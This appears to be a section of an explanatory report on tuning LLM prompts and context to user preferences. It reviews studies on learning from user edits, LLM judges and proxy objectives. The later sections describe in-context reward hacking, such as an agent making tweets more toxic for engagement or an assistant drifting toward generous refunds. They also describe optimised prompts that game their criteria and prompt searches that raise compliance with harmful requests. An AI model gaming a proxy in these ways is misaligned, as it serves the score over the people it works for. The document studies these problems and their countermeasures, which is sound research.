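Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, criticise the use of edits. A draft influences the person who corrects it, so they may settle for an acceptable version that is quite different from what they would have written from scratch. Edit distance is also a crude measure. When they gave models known subsets of the true preferences, the accuracy of the preferences correlated with edit distance at only −0.43. On their own set of tasks, which had more distinctive preferences, the correlation was about zero.

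Their method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user has written independently. It writes its own version of a text, compares it with the user's and revises its description of the user's preferences. It repeats this until the description stops changing, the texts match or it reaches a limit. Then it breaks the description into parts, such as "uses emojis", checks each part against the user's earlier texts and drops those that the texts don't support. The resulting drafts scored 33% better than CIPHER's. Adding examples of the user's writing helped further, and the combination scored up to 9% better than the examples alone. However, GPT-4o played the user in these tests, and language models graded the results.

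Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified versions of these methods with real people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. The participants corrected ten summaries for an assigned audience, either children watching television or busy managers. One group's model was given the last five corrections as examples, another group's kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third group's learned nothing. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, both learning methods outperformed the model that learned nothing after a single correction, then stopped improving. With people, the examples brought no significant improvement between the first summary and the last.

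The running list brought a significant improvement, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust that result. The group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Edit distance can also be low either because the draft was good or because the editor was tired. Across the whole human experiment, the correlation between edit distance and people's own ratings of the drafts was −0.32, so edit distance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

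People also edited differently from GPT-4o. Their revised texts for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. The model correctly inferred that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record by how much, and later summaries stayed just as long.

The final sample was 30 of the 76 people recruited, with 9 to 13 in the other two groups, and the methods didn't search for similar documents as CIPHER does. The results therefore aren't enough to conclude that learning from corrections fails. They are stronger evidence that simulated users make the problem look easier than it is, because their edits are more extreme and more consistent than people's.

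Some of the difficulty comes from partial corrections. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) trained a model's weights on corrections from two kinds of simulated users. "Weak" users fix only some of what they dislike, and "strong" users fix everything. On summaries, training the model to imitate the corrected text cut later editing by 43% with strong users, but by under 2% with weak users. On emails with weak users, training the model only to prefer the corrected text to the draft worked better than imitation. This study had no human participants either, but the lesson probably carries over to prompts. The company should tell its model only that the manager's version is better than the draft, because she may not have fixed everything she dislikes.

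### Written criteria and a judge

The company could also ask the manager to write down what she can of her criteria, and have a language model apply them. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes a search that needs only a starting prompt and criteria in ordinary language. If there is only one prompt, a model writes a variant of it. In each round, the program picks two prompts from its pool at random, whereas the dueling bandits try to choose informative pairs, and generates outputs with both. A judge reads the outputs and the criteria, names the better set and explains what is wrong with the other. The judge doesn't see the prompts, so their wording can't sway it. Another model then rewrites the losing prompt to address the criticism, and the new version joins the pool.

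The researchers ran 15 rounds on each of nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o doing the tasks and GPT-5 as both judge and rewriter. When the judge could see the right answers to the training questions, average accuracy was 87.5%, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%). When the judge couldn't see the answers, average accuracy was 83.9%, and most of that drop came from three tasks.

| Task | Judge saw the right answers | Judge didn't |
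|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.8% | 67.7% |
| Naming geometric shapes | 91.5% | 80.7% |
| Recommending films | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| Average of the other six | 88.0% | 88.2% |

On the pronoun task, adding training questions without their answers didn't help, probably because the judge couldn't identify the correct outputs. The search is limited by how well the judge can apply the criteria. Labels may still have influenced the runs without answers, because when a task has a validation set, the paper's method returns the prompt with the highest validation accuracy.

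Singhal and colleagues also looked for prompt hacking, their term for prompts that satisfy the criteria without serving their purpose. They used 148 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length. One optimised prompt changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Another banned words that weren't in the request. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's, but it also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. If false alarms were equally common among the optimised prompts and the judge missed no hacking, the true rates would be about 28% and 84%.

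Some of what the judge flagged may not be a fault. A person who asked for at least 50 sentences might be happy with 65, and aiming above a minimum is a sensible way to meet it. Whether the extra sentences count as cheating depends on why the person set the minimum, and the request doesn't include the reason.

One remedy was to tell the rewriting model to make as few changes as possible. The share of flagged prompts fell from 37% to 31%, but the share of requests for which all 20 test outputs met every constraint also fell, from 82% to 76%. Hiding the prompts from the judge may have helped too, but the researchers didn't test that separately. They also didn't have people check the judge's findings. In a related test, people with prompting experience rated the quality of 20 prompts and hardly agreed with each other (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The model judge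 was very consistent with itself, but that doesn't show its ratings were right.

### What a proxy costs

A set of criteria with a judge is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the company really wants. Suppose the company scores 100 contexts with such a proxy. Let each context's real quality vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and let the proxy's error, the amount by which it overrates or underrates a context, vary independently with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of

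√(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071.

The best of 100 scores is again about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning context will look about 0.18 better than average. Half of the variation in the scores comes from real quality, so on average half of the winner's lead, about 0.09, is real. If the company could measure real quality directly, it would find a context about 0.125 better than average.

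The calculation is the same as for the winner's curse, but testing the winner on held-out messages won't expose this error. It exposed the winner's curse because that error came from the luck of a small sample, whereas this one is a property of the context. If the judge gives long replies higher scores, it will do so on new messages too, and the winner will again score 0.18 above average. Scoring ten thousand more replies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error.

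A wider search also makes the judge overrate the winner by more. With 10,000 contexts, the winner would look 0.27 better but be only 0.14 better. That is still progress, but it depends on the errors following a normal distribution. Suppose the judge has a weakness that makes it overrate one of the 100 contexts by 0.30. That context would nearly always win, and on average it would really be no better than one picked at random.

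Averaging the proxy with a second one whose errors are independent raises the winner's real lead only from 0.09 to 0.10. Using the proxy as a filter would help more. If the manager reads replies from the ten highest-scoring contexts and can reliably pick the best, the expected gain is about 0.12, nearly as much as if she had judged all 100. Reading the replies also gives her a chance to notice something the criteria left out.

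### When outputs feed back into the context

The searches above optimise a proxy on purpose, but a model can also optimise one during ordinary use. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs affect the world and whose later contexts contain the results. In its example, an agent that writes tweets to attract engagement sees its earlier tweets in the context and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The weights stay the same, and nobody runs a prompt search.

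The support assistant could drift in the same way if its context included customer ratings of its past replies. Generous refunds would get high ratings, so the model might offer more of them. Testing single replies wouldn't reveal this, because the first reply may be fine. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing over more rounds of feedback, with more kinds of feedback loop, and with unusual events added on purpose. These tests can find the problem but don't prevent it.

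The feedback can also be wrong from the start. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, ran prompt searches on a set of harmful requests and recorded how often the model complied. Compliance fell slightly when the search used a helpfulness score that apparently took harmlessness into account, but rose by as much as 18 percentage points when it used a score for correctness alone. Nobody had tampered with either score. The rise came from optimizing a score that left out harmlessness.

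When the researchers let false feedback reach the optimiser, compliance rose by 23 points when the search used the helpfulness score and by 48 when it used the correctness score. They then repeated the helpfulness search, but marked the parts of the input where false feedback might appear so that the optimiser wouldn't treat it as genuine. This cut the rise from 23 points to 7 without making the replies less helpful, though each figure comes from a single run.

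Zhao and colleagues also suggest scoring outputs with several independent measures and investigating any large disagreement, but they didn't test this. The numbers in the earlier example suggest it could work. If two proxies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a context that one of them overrates by 0.30 would stand out. But if both proxies are language models that score long replies too highly, they would overrate the same contexts and the gap would stay small. The company would do better to pair its judge with a different kind of measure, such as the share of customers who have to write again about the same problem.
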